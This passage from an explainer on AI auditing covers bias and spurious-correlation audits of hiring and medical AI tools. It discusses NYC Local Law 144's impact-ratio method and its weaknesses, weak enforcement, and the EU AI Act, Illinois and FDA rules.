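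None of this research concerns AI audits, but the incentives are similar. If an auditor finds a shortcut, the client may be unable to launch its product, and it can hire a different auditor the next year. *Outsider Oversight* therefore suggests that a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or that a central fund pay for the work. It also proposes an oversight board, modeled on the one that supervises financial auditors in the US, which could discipline auditors and stop them from selling other services to the companies they audit.

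The evidence for replacing auditors regularly is more mixed, because auditors who stay longer also learn more about the company's systems. The EU's Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, limits an auditor to ten consecutive years, according to Cen and Alur.

Independence also depends on who controls publication. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit commissioned by HireVue, which sells video-interview software. The auditors reviewed the documentation for one assessment but did not independently evaluate the company's data or models. HireVue controlled public communication of the results and made people sign a nondisclosure agreement to read them. The paper also criticizes the pymetrics audit for letting the company help frame the questions, although its auditors had the final say over what they wrote.

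Outsiders who work without permission can publish more freely but face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers studying its advertising system, and Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch with legal action.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers to get a yearly independent audit of any automated tool that replaces or substantially assists human decisions about hiring or promotion. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that they use the tool.

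The auditor calculates the share of each sex, race or ethnicity that the tool selects, and the same for combinations of these groups. Each share is then divided by the share for the most selected group:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a video-interview tool favors applicants with bookshelves behind them. In a group of 1,000 applicants, 300 have a bookshelf and 180 of them pass (60%). Of the other 700, 140 pass (20%). The group's selection rate is therefore 320 in 1,000, or 32%. If a second group has the same share of applicants with bookshelves and the same pass rates, its selection rate is also 32%. The impact ratio is then 1.0, and the audit doesn't detect the tool's preference for bookshelves.

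The ratio changes only if one group has fewer bookshelves:

| Share with a bookshelf, first group | Share with a bookshelf, second group | Selection rate, second group | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 32% | 1.00 |
| 30% | 20% | 28% | 0.88 |
| 30% | 10% | 24% | 0.75 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, so only the last row would raise concern under that rule. Even then, the audit would show that the second group passes less often, but not that the bookshelf is the reason.

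A counterfactual test would detect the bookshelf's effect in all three cases. If the bookshelf alone causes the difference, adding one to every plain background would raise those applicants' pass rate from 20% to 60%, so at least 40% of the decisions about them would change. Cen and Alur note that the city's rules allow auditors to examine other features of a tool but don't require it. They see no clear need for more than black-box access to calculate the required rates, because the law is about outcomes and not how the tool reaches them.

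*Null Compliance* (2024) calls New York City's audits "disparate impact" audits instead of bias audits because they measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender. An applicant rejected for sitting in front of a plain wall has still been treated arbitrarily, but the law doesn't require anyone to check for that.

### Weaknesses in the published audits

Many of the published audits are also weak evidence about group differences. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected the 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tools.

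Fifty-three percent of the audits reported at least one impact ratio below 0.8, which doesn't violate Local Law 144 because the law sets no minimum ratio. One auditor announced whether tools had "passed" its own standards, but Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which it had failed a tool.

When an employer doesn't have enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the rules allow test data instead, and 16% of the audit reports used it. In some cases, the auditors had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the scores contained no information about the tool. Cen and Alur point out that the term "statistically significant" is a problem because the rules don't say what the auditor should presume. If the auditor presumes that the tool is fair and it is, more data won't produce a significant result except by chance.

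Missing information about applicants is a more common problem, affecting 83% of the audits. To see how much it could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rate for each group. If a group has n known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x applicants didn't give the relevant information, its selection rate lies between

s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x)

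Suppose 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women pass, and another 50 applicants don't state their sex. The women's reported impact ratio is 0.8. If those 50 were all women, the ratio could be as low as 0.53, if none of them passed (40 of 150 women), or as high as 1.2, if all of them did (90 of 150).

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8, though the researchers acknowledge that its assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%.

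For tools that give scores, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the cutoff an employer uses. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply and half of each group score above the median, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20 applicants and 15 of them are men, the ratio of interview rates is 0.33. Employers can also rely on audits that pool data from several companies, so a published result may include little or no data from the employer that posted it.

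### How the city has enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day. It relied mainly on complaints and received only two about hiring tools during the period that the state comptroller later reviewed, according to Hoodline (2026). Rejected applicants have little reason to complain about a shortcut, because nobody tells them that something like a bookshelf might have affected the result.

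In an audit published in December 2025, the comptroller called the enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75% of the comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools never reached the department. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the comptroller found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. Inspectors could try different backgrounds during a demonstration, although the law doesn't require them to.

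Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they wrote their 2025 paper. That may change under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive department with more staff and a focus that includes algorithmic decisions. The law firm advises companies to inventory their automated hiring tools.

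Recent proposals would make the audits easier to find and check. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit them to a public repository, keep old versions online and use a standard format. They also want auditors to test for bias against more groups. A city bill reported by Hoodline would create an office to run an online complaint portal and recommend enforcement actions. These changes would help outsiders compare audits, but auditors would still need to test a model with different backgrounds to find out whether a bookshelf affects its scores.

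### Europe, Illinois and medical devices

The EU AI Act comes closer to addressing the causes of shortcuts. As adopted in 2024, it requires the training and test data of high-risk systems to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and developers must examine the data for certain biases. The systems must also be appropriately accurate and robust, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. High-risk systems include hiring software and many medical devices.

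These rules don't require a specific test for shortcuts. A developer could report high accuracy on test images that contain the same hospital tag as the training images. A strict assessor might object that the model isn't robust or that its data aren't representative, but the outcome depends largely on the technical standards and the assessor.

The Act requires a conformity assessment before a high-risk system goes on sale and again after a substantial change. Cen and Alur note that either the developer or an outside organization, called a notified body, may carry out the assessment. Under the 2024 text, developers of hiring software assess their own systems. Certain biometric systems need a notified body if the developer hasn't fully applied the official standards, and medical devices that already require a notified body still need one.

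None of these duties applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

Illinois will require large developers of frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose systems) to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). Similar laws in California and New York focus on published safety frameworks and serious incidents. The Illinois audits therefore probably won't cover spurious correlations in hiring or medical classifiers, unless the developer's safety framework covers them.

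Medical regulators have more direct experience with the problem. In 2021, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and its Canadian and British counterparts published guiding principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is that developers should keep training and test data independent, accounting for any overlap in patients, hospitals and how staff collected the data. A developer who followed it closely would test an X-ray model at a second hospital. But the principles aren't binding, and *Outsider Oversight* reported in 2022 that the FDA largely deferred to companies' own tests on limited, retrospective data.

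The FDA also collects reports of problems with devices already in use. Such reports can reveal repeated errors, but a doctor who reports a missed case of pneumonia will rarely know that the model relied on a marker in the corner of the image. Certification doesn't rule out shortcuts either, since the melanoma classifier that reacted to surgical ink had European certification.
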